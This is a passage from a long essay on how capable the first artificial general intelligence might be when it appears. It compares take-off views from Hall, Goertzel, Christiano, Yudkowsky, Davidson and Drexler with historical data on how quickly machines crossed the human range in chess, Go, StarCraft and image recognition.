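The model assumes that large steps have no special connection with generality. If the same missing idea both makes a machine general and causes a large jump in ability, the crossing step is always large, and the last row applies even if every other step is small. Builders could make a small crossing step more likely by deliberately testing many small increases.

X also has to measure what a system can do, so a steady trend on some other measure does not show that X is small. Matthew Barnett, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that language models had mostly kept to a steady trend on a standard measure of how well they predict text. Another commenter, the writer Gwern, replied that you can't tell from such scores that a model at 0.80 will be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless.

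The model also treats ability as a single number, so it cannot represent a machine that is far above the human range at some tasks and below it at others. Within those limits, the dispute depends on how large the steps are relative to the human range, and researchers can try to measure both the steps and the range.

### Goertzel's semihard take-off

In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), on The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel took a position between Hall's slow climb and Yudkowsky's sudden one. He thought it pretty unlikely that an AGI would go from below human level to far above it in five minutes, because people watching it would probably notice if it ordered a lot of hardware or behaved strangely on the network. He expected the rise to take a few years and involve many people and institutions. In one version he mentions, an AGI goes from toddler level to human level in five years, and to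 superhuman level in five more.

A first AGI with a toddler's abilities starts even lower than Rosie. If we set the threshold at the least able adults instead, how far the first AGI overshoots it depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means just above the best people, and somebody finishes a new version each year, each version advances by a fifth of the human range. The first one over the threshold would then be, on average, a tenth of the way up the human range. If it means far above the best people, the yearly steps are longer and the overshoot is larger. Goertzel's timetable is at least twice as fast as Hall's, but it still implies a low start unless new versions are rare.

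### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano argues that before anybody has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. He turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That pattern of growth would be evidence about the effects of AI, but it would not show how capable the first AGI will be.

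In another part of his essay, Christiano says he thinks universality is so useful that designers will want it as early as they can get it, even if the systems that have it are expensive or slow. The first universal systems would therefore be weaker than people. Yudkowsky, who rejects most of the essay, calls this "very plausibly true".

The two are much closer on the starting level than their reputation suggests, and disagree mainly about the steps that follow. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a weak general system given a hundred times more computing power should take five years to get anywhere interesting. Neither would be surprised by a low start if the threshold is the point where systems first become general. If the threshold is the level of a scientist, one of the later steps crosses it, and Yudkowsky thinks that step could be enormous. He also warns that a system might have remarkable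 skills when it first becomes general, since training on huge amounts of data can teach a machine to write code or play superhuman Go without much general intelligence.

His main evidence for large steps is the comparison between chimpanzees and people, which Hall also made. A small genetic change brought a large gain in generality. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so it could leave an easy improvement unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies look for every improvement that makes their products more useful.

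Christiano's answer weakens the chimpanzee comparison as evidence for large steps, but it does not show that the steps in AI will be small. Astral Codex Ten reports that he himself put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three. He and Yudkowsky later bet on whether AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky, who thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did, won the bet. The result is slight evidence that progress is faster than Christiano expected, but it is almost no evidence about the size of the steps, since it concerns only one contest.

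### Davidson's estimate and its revisions

Before his work with Houlden, Tom Davidson had built a broader model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. The central quantity in Davidson's model is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. In 2023 his best guess for cognitive tasks was that the second kind needs ten thousand times as much as the first. Assuming that AGI comes this century, he gave about a 25 per cent chance of getting from the first to the second in under a year, 50 per cent in under three years and 80 per cent in under ten. Hall's minimum of a decade would therefore be on the slow side, though the two men were not estimating the length of quite the same transition.

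Davidson's AGI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, so it starts high by definition. Under a lower threshold, the first AGI would appear before AI can do every task, and its level would depend on how many systems companies finish as AI goes from doing 20 per cent of tasks to doing all of them. If each system has ten times the effective compute of the last, getting from 20 to 100 per cent takes four steps. If the remaining tasks are spread evenly over those steps, each new system adds a fifth of all tasks, and the first one over the threshold overshoots it by a tenth of all tasks on average. The first AGI would then start fairly low, even if going from 20 to 100 per cent takes only a year or two.

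Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. AI Futures Project reports that, with the newer data, his model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would go from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take under three years. In early 2026, AI Futures Project made its predicted dates for the automation of coding about a year and a half earlier. These forecasts don't include a stage for a machine like Rosie. Their first milestone is a machine that can replace every programmer at a leading AI company, and they don't specify what else it can do.

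*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* now allows for retraining, which makes the rise slower but may also make the steps between systems larger. If researchers collect improvements while one model is in use and then put them all into the next, fewer systems will appear during the rise, and each will be further above the one before. The public would have more time before the first AGI arrived, but that AGI could still start well up the human range.

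## The argument that early systems would be narrow specialists

Hall's low start and the arbitrary start both assume that one machine will be the first general mind, but differ over how intelligent it will be. People who expect narrow specialists doubt that assumption. If advanced AI arrives as thousands of separate systems, each excellent at one kind of work, there may never be a first AGI, and so no starting level. The arguments for this view come mostly from learning theory and economics. They explain well why companies build specialists, but they give much less reason to think that nobody can build a general machine.

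### Inductive bias

To generalize beyond the cases it has seen, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some explanations over others. Suppose mushrooms differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red, which makes 1,024 possible kinds. A learner with no bias treats every way of dividing them into edible and poisonous as equally likely. After being told whether each of 1,000 kinds is edible, it still can't predict the other 24 better than chance, because for every rule that fits the evidence and classifies the next kind as edible, another fits equally well and classifies it as poisonous.

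A second learner assumes that a single feature determines whether a mushroom is poisonous. That leaves only 20 possible rules, since the presence or absence of any of the ten features could indicate poison. Ten randomly chosen mushrooms are then enough to identify the right rule at least 98 per cent of the time. But if the poison depends on two features together, this learner will never find the right rule, however many mushrooms it sees.

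The two learners illustrate the trade-off between speed and breadth that Hall described. He compares it to an old problem in AI programming: powerful methods fail outside their own area, and general methods fail on large problems. People who take the argument further conclude that any learning system good enough to be useful must be a specialist.

The mushroom example also shows a weakness in the argument. A third learner considers every rule that uses at most two features. That gives it 472 rules, about 24 times as many as the second learner, yet it needs only 35 mushrooms to be equally reliable. In simple cases like this one, the evidence a learner needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rules it considers. A broader learner therefore needs more data, but a designer with plenty of data may be able to supply it.

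Hall's own answer was his community of minds, in which some member may have the bias that suits the problem even if most do not. This keeps the group general but concedes that its members may be specialists. Hall thought the concession harmless, because anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could also build one that emulates the whole scientific community.

Hall also remarked that people have a general ability to learn, whose bias comes from experience and can point in any direction. This may be the better answer. A learner that has studied the mushrooms of five islands, and found that two features are always enough to classify them, can start on the sixth with a bias learned from the first five. The argument for specialists assumes that the learner starts every task fresh, so it leaves out how learning one task helps with the next.

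### Szabo and the division of labour

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract", thinks an all-round intelligence conflicts with the extreme specialization of modern economies. Engineers have been putting human intelligence into machines piece by piece for centuries, first arithmetic and later logic, accounting and typesetting. Each went through a period of very rapid growth, but intelligence in general did not. At the start of the twentieth century, doing sums in one's head was a leading sign of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of sums for every one that a person does, and few people mind. Szabo expects more machines like these, which are excellent at one task and can't do others. Even if a general intelligence were possible, he thinks, specialized machines would easily beat it in the market.

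His history is accurate, but people specialize partly for reasons that apply less to software. A person learns slowly and can do only one job at a time. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that the slow pace of human learning forces people to divide knowledge among themselves, and he thinks similar considerations apply to machines. But a company can train a general model once and use it everywhere. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a specialist costs $10 million to train from scratch, while a general model costs $1 billion and another $1 million to adapt to each task. Specialists are cheaper for up to 111 tasks, and the general model is cheaper for any larger number. (This leaves out running costs, which favour a small specialist if the same task comes up billions of times a day.)

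A general machine can also use specialist systems instead of competing with them, as an accountant uses a calculator. Drexler expected neural networks to use ordinary software in this way, for example to simulate physics or do algebra.

Szabo's second argument was that machines would improve mainly in fields that computers could simulate. The methods he had worked with, which breed designs by trial and error, need an accurate simulation of whatever they are designing. John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, had produced about twenty useful inventions in about twenty years, largely in electronics, where simulations are good. Szabo also thought that almost everything in Wikipedia was meaningless to machines. Language models have since learned a great deal from text without a simulator, so this argument no longer supports a narrow start. It still fits the finding that AI systems handle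 very large programming jobs much better when the results are easy to check.

### Hall's accountant

Hall concluded that a newly built AI should specialize and trade. He presented a workshop paper, *Engineering Utopia*, at AGI-08, the first conference on AGI. According to prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, Hall argued there that the first AGIs would be few and would have to trade with people for things they could not make, but that they would trade only among themselves once they were numerous and knew enough. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, a February 2009 post that Hall took from a paper he gave at the same conference, works out the economics for a single machine.

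Hall estimated that about 30,000 people were working to improve AI, and assumed that together they improved it as fast as computer chips improve under Moore's law. One researcher's share of that is about 0.002 per cent a year. A human-level AI that spent even a tenth of its resources on improving itself would gain almost nothing. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. An AI that was good at designing chips should sell chip designs and buy its software. Getting better at everything else would not change this, because the companies it buys from would be getting better too.

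The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Hall says it still holds if the AI spends all its resources on improving itself and 300 researchers are enough to keep up with Moore's law. In that case one researcher contributes about 0.2 per cent a year, while the market as a whole improves by about 60 per cent.

This is a good argument against a lone machine improving itself in secret, but it doesn't show that the machine would be narrow. Hall assumes from the start that his accountant is a human-level AI that can learn. It does accounting because the work pays, and it could presumably learn another trade if the pay fell.

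The argument also assumes a starting level. Hall complains that stories of an overnight take-off are circular because they assume superhuman ability from the start, but his own calculation assumes that the AI is worth one human researcher. JamesG, a commenter on the post, objected that a computer would have enormous advantages in arithmetic and memory, and could improve itself many times faster than people can. An AI worth 30,000 researchers would match the whole field on its first day, and would have less reason to specialize in other work such as accountancy. Hall's conclusion therefore can't help settle where the first AGI would start, because it depends on the starting level he assumes.

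Copying makes specialization matter even less. Hall imagines 30,000 researchers resigning in favour of 30,000 copies of an AI that can do their work. He calculates that if hardware and software both improved at the rate of Moore's law, the copies would be doing the work of about five billion people ten years later. An owner could also assign half the copies to accounting and use their earnings to pay for the half doing research. Each copy would then have a specialized job while running the same general system.

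### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, developed the fullest version of this argument in a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service is anything an AI system does for somebody, such as translating a letter or steering a car. Drexler thinks a large enough collection of services could do whatever people want from an AGI.

Drexler begins by arguing that AI is gradually automating human tasks, and so will gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Progress could then become very fast without any system rewriting itself. When Drexler wrote, programs were already finding better designs for neural networks, although people had to define what the programs searched through and supply the fundamental ideas. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that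 choosing the settings for training, another laborious part of the work, would need human judgement. DeepMind then published a method that did it better than people.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) interprets Drexler as leaving a larger role for people. In its account, each service solves certain research problems and human researchers combine the results. According to the review, automating every step would be possible in theory but an odd project that nobody would choose first. Drexler's own argument allows for more automation. If every research task can be automated, so can combining the results, and he says in the talk that the need for human insight will eventually shrink.

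Narrow services could add up to wide ability. If a customer wanted a chemical plant, for example, one service could interpret the request, others could handle the chemistry, machinery and finances, and another could coordinate them. Drexler points out that the coordinating service, like a manager, needs only a little of the others' expertise.

The system also has to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a vector, a long list of numbers, chosen so that a service's vector is close to those of the tasks it does well. The system then looks for the services whose vectors are closest to the task's. Software could already find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in a few thousandths of a second. If no service is close enough, the request goes to one that trains a new system for the task. If that isn't enough, the request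 goes to slower and more expensive services that do AI research.

This last resort makes the collection general, because it lets the collection extend itself to tasks that nobody planned for. Drexler said in his talk that the C in his abbreviation, CAIS, "does the work of the G in AGI". But if the collection is an AGI, it does have a starting level. Companies would presumably sell each service as soon as it was good enough, and keep improving it. By the time the collection covered enough tasks to cross the AGI threshold, the oldest services might be far better than any person, while the newest were barely adequate. So, unlike Rosie, the collection might be superhuman at much of what it did when it was only just broad enough to qualify.

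Drexler still thinks that people will probably build a single general agent unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many want to, but he expects it to come after services that are already superhuman. Its builders could use those services to design it, and could presumably connect it to them. Drexler doesn't discuss how intelligent the agent would be at first, but his account gives little reason to expect a low level. The first unified AGI could therefore start at a high level even if early AI systems were narrow.

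### General models and their many jobs

Drexler argued for separate services partly because he doubted that it made sense to treat training in unrelated skills as a single task. He asked his audience to imagine one system learning organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control tennis-playing robots. He asked what its makers would reward it for, and added, "why do we think of that as one task?"

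Language models gave a reason for one system to learn two of Drexler's three examples, organic chemistry and ancient Greek. They learn to predict the next word, which is the same task in both subjects. Tennis is harder, since text contains little information about how to move a racket. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Later models could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write programs without a separate system for each. Companies adapt them to particular jobs with some further training or with instructions alone. When training a model takes something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, few companies would want to train a new one for every task.

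Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, and that language models show how one general technology can provide many of them. He concludes from this that general ability makes it easier to specialize.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, uses a translator as its main example of a safe service. Drexler wanted the translator to know psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because understanding a book helps in translating it. Such a system would have broad knowledge and be narrow only in the work its owners give it.

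Drexler also described a translation system in which a managing part of the network sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. Nobody assigned the experts specialties, but during training they came to handle different features of language. The design increased the model's capacity by up to a thousand times. Drexler took this as evidence for the advantage of specialization. But the experts learned together as parts of one model, so the example is much better evidence for specialization within a system than for a world of separate systems.

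### When a general model is sold as a specialist

A law firm that buys an assistant that only checks contracts might not be able to tell whether the underlying model is narrow or general. The seller may have given a general model some instructions and access to the firm's files. This makes the product narrow but leaves the model general, so anyone who could remove the instructions would find that it also writes programs and plans holidays. Or the seller may have trained a small model to imitate a large one on contracts alone, a technique called distillation, which Drexler lists among the ways to limit what a system can do. The small model would then lack most of the large model's other abilities, and the product would be narrow AI in the full sense.

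Szabo and Drexler could therefore be right about the market and still be wrong about the systems behind it. Thousands of products might each do one job, as they expected, while most of them ran on a handful of general models. It would then make sense to ask how capable those models were when they first worked. The answer might be an uneven set of abilities instead of a single level, but it would not depend on how many products each model's makers sell.

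The difference affects how much warning people would have of general AI. Someone who judged progress by the products on sale might think it was still far off, because every product seemed to do only one thing. The companies that trained the models would know better, since they could test a model on other work before anyone restricted it to one kind, such as contracts.

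## How wide the human range is: brains, workers and game-playing machines

In the overshoot model, the starting level depends on the size of the steps between systems relative to the human range. The wider the range, the less easily builders can jump over it and the more time they have at the service-worker level.

The "width" of the human range can mean how much human brains differ, how much people's results differ, or how much work engineers must do to get a machine from one end of the range to the other. Only the engineering work bears directly on the level at which the first artificial general intelligence would start. It is also the hardest to know beforehand, so writers have tended to infer it from brains or from results, which lead to opposite conclusions.

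### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known case for a narrow human range is a drawing that Yudkowsky describes in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because we deal only with minds in that range. Yudkowsky's scale also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee. All four are near the left-hand end, with Einstein close beside the village idiot, and the line continues far to the right, toward greater intelligence.

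The drawing shows how much brain designs differ. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky supposes that only minor genetic differences separate them. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either man's. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart, but this is weak evidence, since someone who has never learned chess can't tell a good club player from a grandmaster either. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things, since Einstein's physics is far beyond anything the village idiot could do, however similar their brains.

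Yudkowsky added an argument from evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Natural selection needed hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus*, and far less time to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He would therefore be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build a machine at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. Because people and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, he also thinks it would be surprising if engineers could match chimpanzee intelligence and then fail to reach human intelligence.

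He allowed that engineers might, as an exception, match the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, using methods that don't carry over to what people do, as they had with chess programs. But this may be the normal case. AI hasn't progressed from the abilities of a mouse to those of a chimpanzee and then a person, and language models could write essays before any robot could move about a forest like an ape. The order and timing in which abilities evolved are therefore a doubtful guide to when engineers will reproduce them.

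Yudkowsky also concedes that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and he thinks some probably never could. This is hard to reconcile with his drawing. If so, people with the same brain anatomy differ in what they can understand at all, as well as in how quickly they understand it. That difference is large for an employer who wants a machine to do engineering.

### What brain size can tell us

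A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and, by the usual estimates, about three times as many nerve cells (86 billion against about 28 billion). Neither ratio measures the difference in intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks most of that difference comes from better algorithms, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have got from *Australopithecus* to people much sooner if a fourfold enlargement had been enough. People have also achieved more than chimpanzees, including landing on the Moon, partly because there are so many of us and we can tell each other what we have learned.

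Brain size also varies a good deal among people. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The 450 cubic centimetre difference between the largest and smallest human brains is nearly as big as the 550 cubic centimetre difference between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain.

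Brain volume is a very weak proxy for intelligence, however, as Slate Star Codex grants. Yudkowsky cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel for a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured intelligence. Size therefore accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, the square of the correlation. People whose brains are two standard deviations larger than average would score, on average, 0.6 standard deviations, or nine IQ points, above the mean. Size itself may not cause even this difference, because childhood nutrition could affect both brains and test scores.

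Brain size explains so little of the difference in intelligence between people that we can hardly use it to estimate how long machines would take to get from Rosie to Einstein. If size were all that mattered, they would cross the human range in about eight weeks, because the largest of the 46 brains was 1.43 times the size of the smallest and Google DeepMind's researchers estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Yudkowsky gives the example of John von Neumann, widely reputed to have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person without having a brain twice as large, so we can't judge from brain volume how hard it would be to build whatever made the difference.

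Anyone who puts animals and people on one scale also has to choose whether to compare them by division or subtraction, and the choice affects how close together the village idiot and Einstein look. The encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. By division, the gap between mice and chimpanzees is the larger one, because chimpanzees score five times as high as mice and people only three times as high as chimpanzees. Subtraction reverses the order, since chimpanzees are two points above mice and people are five points above chimpanzees. Slate Star Codex leaves open which to prefer, and nothing in the biology shows which is right.

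### People at work

Differences in what people produce suggest a much wider range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects several figures. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Some people think programmers differ by a similar factor, but others dispute this. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. All these people were already good enough to be in their field, so including everyone else would probably show even larger differences.

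Such ratios depend heavily on the test. Putnam problems are so hard that very able students can score zero, but the same students would all get nearly full marks on a school arithmetic paper. Output also depends on training, character and luck. AI Impacts takes the figures as evidence that the distance from a mediocre mind to a genius is many times the distance below the mediocre mind, but it admits it doesn't know how much of the difference comes from general ability.

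A small difference in ability can produce a large difference in output if a job has many steps and a mistake at any of them spoils the result. Suppose one worker gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent of the time. In a job with one step, the better worker succeeds 1.1 times as often. In a job with ten steps, the better worker succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent. In a job with fifty steps, the better worker succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 0.5 per cent, a difference of more than a hundred times.

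Much simple work has few steps, or lets people correct their mistakes easily. A maid who misses a spot can wipe the table again, while a researcher who makes an unnoticed error in the first month may waste a year. Output should therefore vary much less among maids than among researchers, even if both groups varied equally in accuracy. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion: How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* suspects that the kind of skill also matters, with people differing most at specifically human activities, such as programming and writing fiction, and less at things that other animals also do, such as finding the way through a maze.

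If that is right, the human range is wider for some jobs than for others. A machine barely able to clean a house would need only a modest gain in output to match the best cleaners, while one barely able to do research could be far behind the best researchers. But a large gain in output is not necessarily hard to achieve. In the example with fifty steps, the hundredfold difference comes entirely from raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent, and one good idea might be enough to do that. Differences in output measure how much an improvement would be worth to an employer, but not how long it would take to make.

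### Crossing times for five skills

Machines that have already overtaken people at some skill provide more direct evidence, because engineers did the work and left some record of the dates. AI Impacts, the research group for which Katja Grace writes, has estimated how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best or most highly trained people. Its findings for five skills are these:

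| Skill | Beginner level | Top level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of about 800, by 1957 | Rating above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Able to beat novices, about 1956 | Six draws with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than a human beginner, before 1987 | Win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Able to beat someone who has just learned the game, 1998 | Win over a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
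| Image recognition | Fewer errors than a typical untrained person, 2012 | Fewer errors than a practised annotator, 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The 38-year figure for draughts, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, runs from a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 to Chinook, which drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew from the match with pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so the true crossing may have taken longer.

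For StarCraft, a computer game of war and resource management, the starting date rests on private conversations. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, gathered from people who write StarCraft programs that one could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out. The period ends when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa by five games to nil. He seems to have finished thirteenth in that year's world championship circuit, so this was a broadly professional level, not a champion's. The comparison also depends on whether a program may give commands faster than human hands can, and AlphaStar was playing the sequel, StarCraft II. (Korzekwa gives the crossing time as 21 years, although his dates are 20 years apart.)

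### Chess from 1957 to 2020

Chess gives the most detailed picture, because players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. If one player's rating is higher than another's by *d* points, the formula for their expected scores is

stronger player's score / weaker player's score = 10^(d/400).

A lead of 400 rating points therefore means that the stronger player is expected to score ten times as much as the weaker one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. The highest human rating at the time of the study was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. A beginner was about 2,080 rating points below that, and would be expected to score one point for about every 160,000 that Carlsen scored.

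The first complete chess program, Bernstein's, dates from about 1957. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a rating of about 800 for a machine from that year, probably the same one, but he doesn't seem to have named a source. If he was right, machines played like human beginners as soon as they could play a whole game. Another graph, also without a source, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which is hard to believe if the first complete program came about seven years later.

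By 1984 the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had a rating of 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, so after 27 years machines were only slightly better than an average player. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was then rated 2795, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Most people remember that date, and Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, also puts the climb from beginner to Kasparov at about four decades. But a program can win one match without deserving the higher rating, so the later study dates the overtaking of humans to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. Kasparov's best rating was 2851, and even Carlsen has never reached Rybka's level. In July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558.

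Programs gained an average of 31 rating points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 a year from 1984 to 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Ratings from separate lists of people and machines are not strictly comparable, but these figures show no pause at the human level and no sudden acceleration after it. Bostrom expected AI to pass the human level in this way, although these programs approached it slowly.

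While chess programs were crossing the human range, they gained an average of 43 points a year, or about 2 per cent of that range. Suppose someone had decided in 1957 to count a machine as a real chess player once it was better than the average human player, and had checked the best program every year. At a steady pace, the first program to pass would have been about 20 points above the threshold, or 1 per cent of the human range, so gradual progress in chess did mean a low start.

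These programs improved slowly partly because of how they worked. A commenter on Slate Star Codex points out that early programs chose a move by examining all possible sequences of moves up to a certain length. If each position offers 30 moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computation. With computers doubling in speed every two years, that would take about ten years of hardware progress, so exponential growth in hardware produced only steady growth in skill. Better methods let programs skip unpromising sequences. In a test described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, better algorithms accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of chess progress and faster computers for the rest.

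These figures allow a rough guess at how long the same climb would take at today's pace. At one doubling every two years, hardware doubled about 24 times between 1957 and 2006. If that produced half of the progress, the whole climb required about 49 doublings of effective compute, or roughly fifteen tenfold increases. If it produced only 30 per cent, the climb required about twenty-five tenfold increases. At one tenfold increase a year, the climb would take between 15 and 25 years instead of 49. This is only a guide, because it applies a single test to half a century of chess. But it suggests that the time needed to cross the human range isn't fixed and depends on the growth of computing and the methods people use.

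### Go and images

Programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range in Go, but they covered the last part in one large step. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which rarely played in human tournaments. According to Slate Star Codex, the best program in 1997 needed an eleven-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

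The size of the overshoot in Go depends on the threshold. If the test had been to beat a keen amateur, the first program to pass would have been only just good enough, as in chess. The first to pass a test of beating a professional would have been AlphaGo, which was among the best players in the world within six months. An observer who had followed computer Go since the 1980s would have had good reason to expect small steps, but the most important step, past professional level, was a large one.

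Image recognition is the fastest crossing in the table, and it included a large step. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes its beginner level from five untrained people, whose median error rate was 19 per cent. Its top level is 5.1 per cent, the error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* records that every team's program got at least a quarter of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, cut the error rate to 15.3 per cent. Its first result was therefore already about a quarter of the way from the untrained people's level to the annotator's. Another network reached 4.5 per cent in 2015.

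Machines crossed the human range on ImageNet in only three years, but that range was probably narrow. Carlsen had played chess since childhood, while nobody makes a career of naming ImageNet pictures. If thousands of people had trained for it from the age of five, the best might have had an error rate well below 5.1 per cent, and machines would have taken longer to cross the range.

Machines have also started at very different levels on different skills. The first complete chess program seems to have played like a beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that automated systems for diagnosing this form of eye damage began just below the level of human experts and took about ten years to reach it. That high starting level may partly reflect what researchers choose to publish, since a machine that reads eye scans like an untrained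 person would be of little use. Still, the example shows that a machine's first recorded level at a skill need not be at the bottom of the human range.

### Similar brains and different results

Grace starts with genetics to explain the conflict between brains and games. Every generation has new harmful mutations, so people will differ in intelligence whether or not the human brain is hard to improve. AI Impacts argues that breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. On this view, neither the similarity of human brains nor the difference in their results is much evidence of how long engineers will need.

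Slate Star Codex finds the genetic explanation incomplete, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems vastly larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. It considers the possibility that brains are badly suited to chess. A girl whose powerful computer is locked to run only the building game Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would manage only a few operations a second. Human brains may play chess in a similarly roundabout way. The worst players would then be almost as bad as possible, and the wide range in chess would tell us little about abilities that the brain evolved for. Driving counts against this idea. It uses vision and movement, which the brain did evolve for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

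Another possibility is that the human range is immense. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee in five years and the village idiot seven and a half years later, and would then need another 37 and a half years to reach Einstein. AI would spend most of its history within the human range, which would leave plenty of time for a machine like Rosie. But Slate Star Codex also argues that if evolution covered such a large distance so quickly, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design works, and engineers might be able to take AI across the human range quickly too, even if that range is wide.

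The choice of skills may also make crossings look slower than they usually are, since a fair sample would probably include more fast ones. One commenter on the essay notes that people hold contests against computers only where both sides have a chance, so nobody organises one at compiling spreadsheets. Machines overtook people at long arithmetic so quickly and thoroughly that there was little to record. The AI Impacts researchers say they haven't investigated arithmetic enough to include it, and most of their examples are board games.

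Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that this took less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is much slower than his drawing led many readers to expect, but faster than Hall's decade or two.

### Skills that machines learn

Programmers supplied most of the methods that early chess programs used, while AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaStar learned their skills in training. Trained systems seem to have crossed the human range faster, but the table isn't proof of this. In Go and StarCraft, hand-written programs had spent many years in the human range before a trained system passed the top of it. Image recognition is the only row in which trained networks crossed the whole range, and its top level was a practised annotator. The later projects also had much faster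 computers, so training doesn't explain all of the difference in speed.

Chess allows a closer comparison, because people have built strong chess programs both by hand and by training. In 2017 DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules and let it play against itself, starting with random moves. Within a day, it played better than any person. DeepMind put its rating just below 3500, about 600 points above Carlsen's record. AlphaZero thus took hours to cross the range that had taken chess programmers 49 years.

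Hardly anyone outside DeepMind saw AlphaZero at the levels in between. The best chess programs were already far above the human range, so AlphaZero didn't cause a 49-year jump in their strength. But if nobody had written a chess program before 2017, the first one could have started about 600 points above the best human player, whereas the first one in 1957 started as a beginner. The difference comes from the method and the computers available, since the skill and the human range are the same in both cases.

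A chess program can play as many games against itself as its builders have the computing power to run, and the rules always determine the result. No such game covers all of a secretary's or a scientist's work, so the builders of a general system have to find other ways to train it.

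## What sets the level of a trained model

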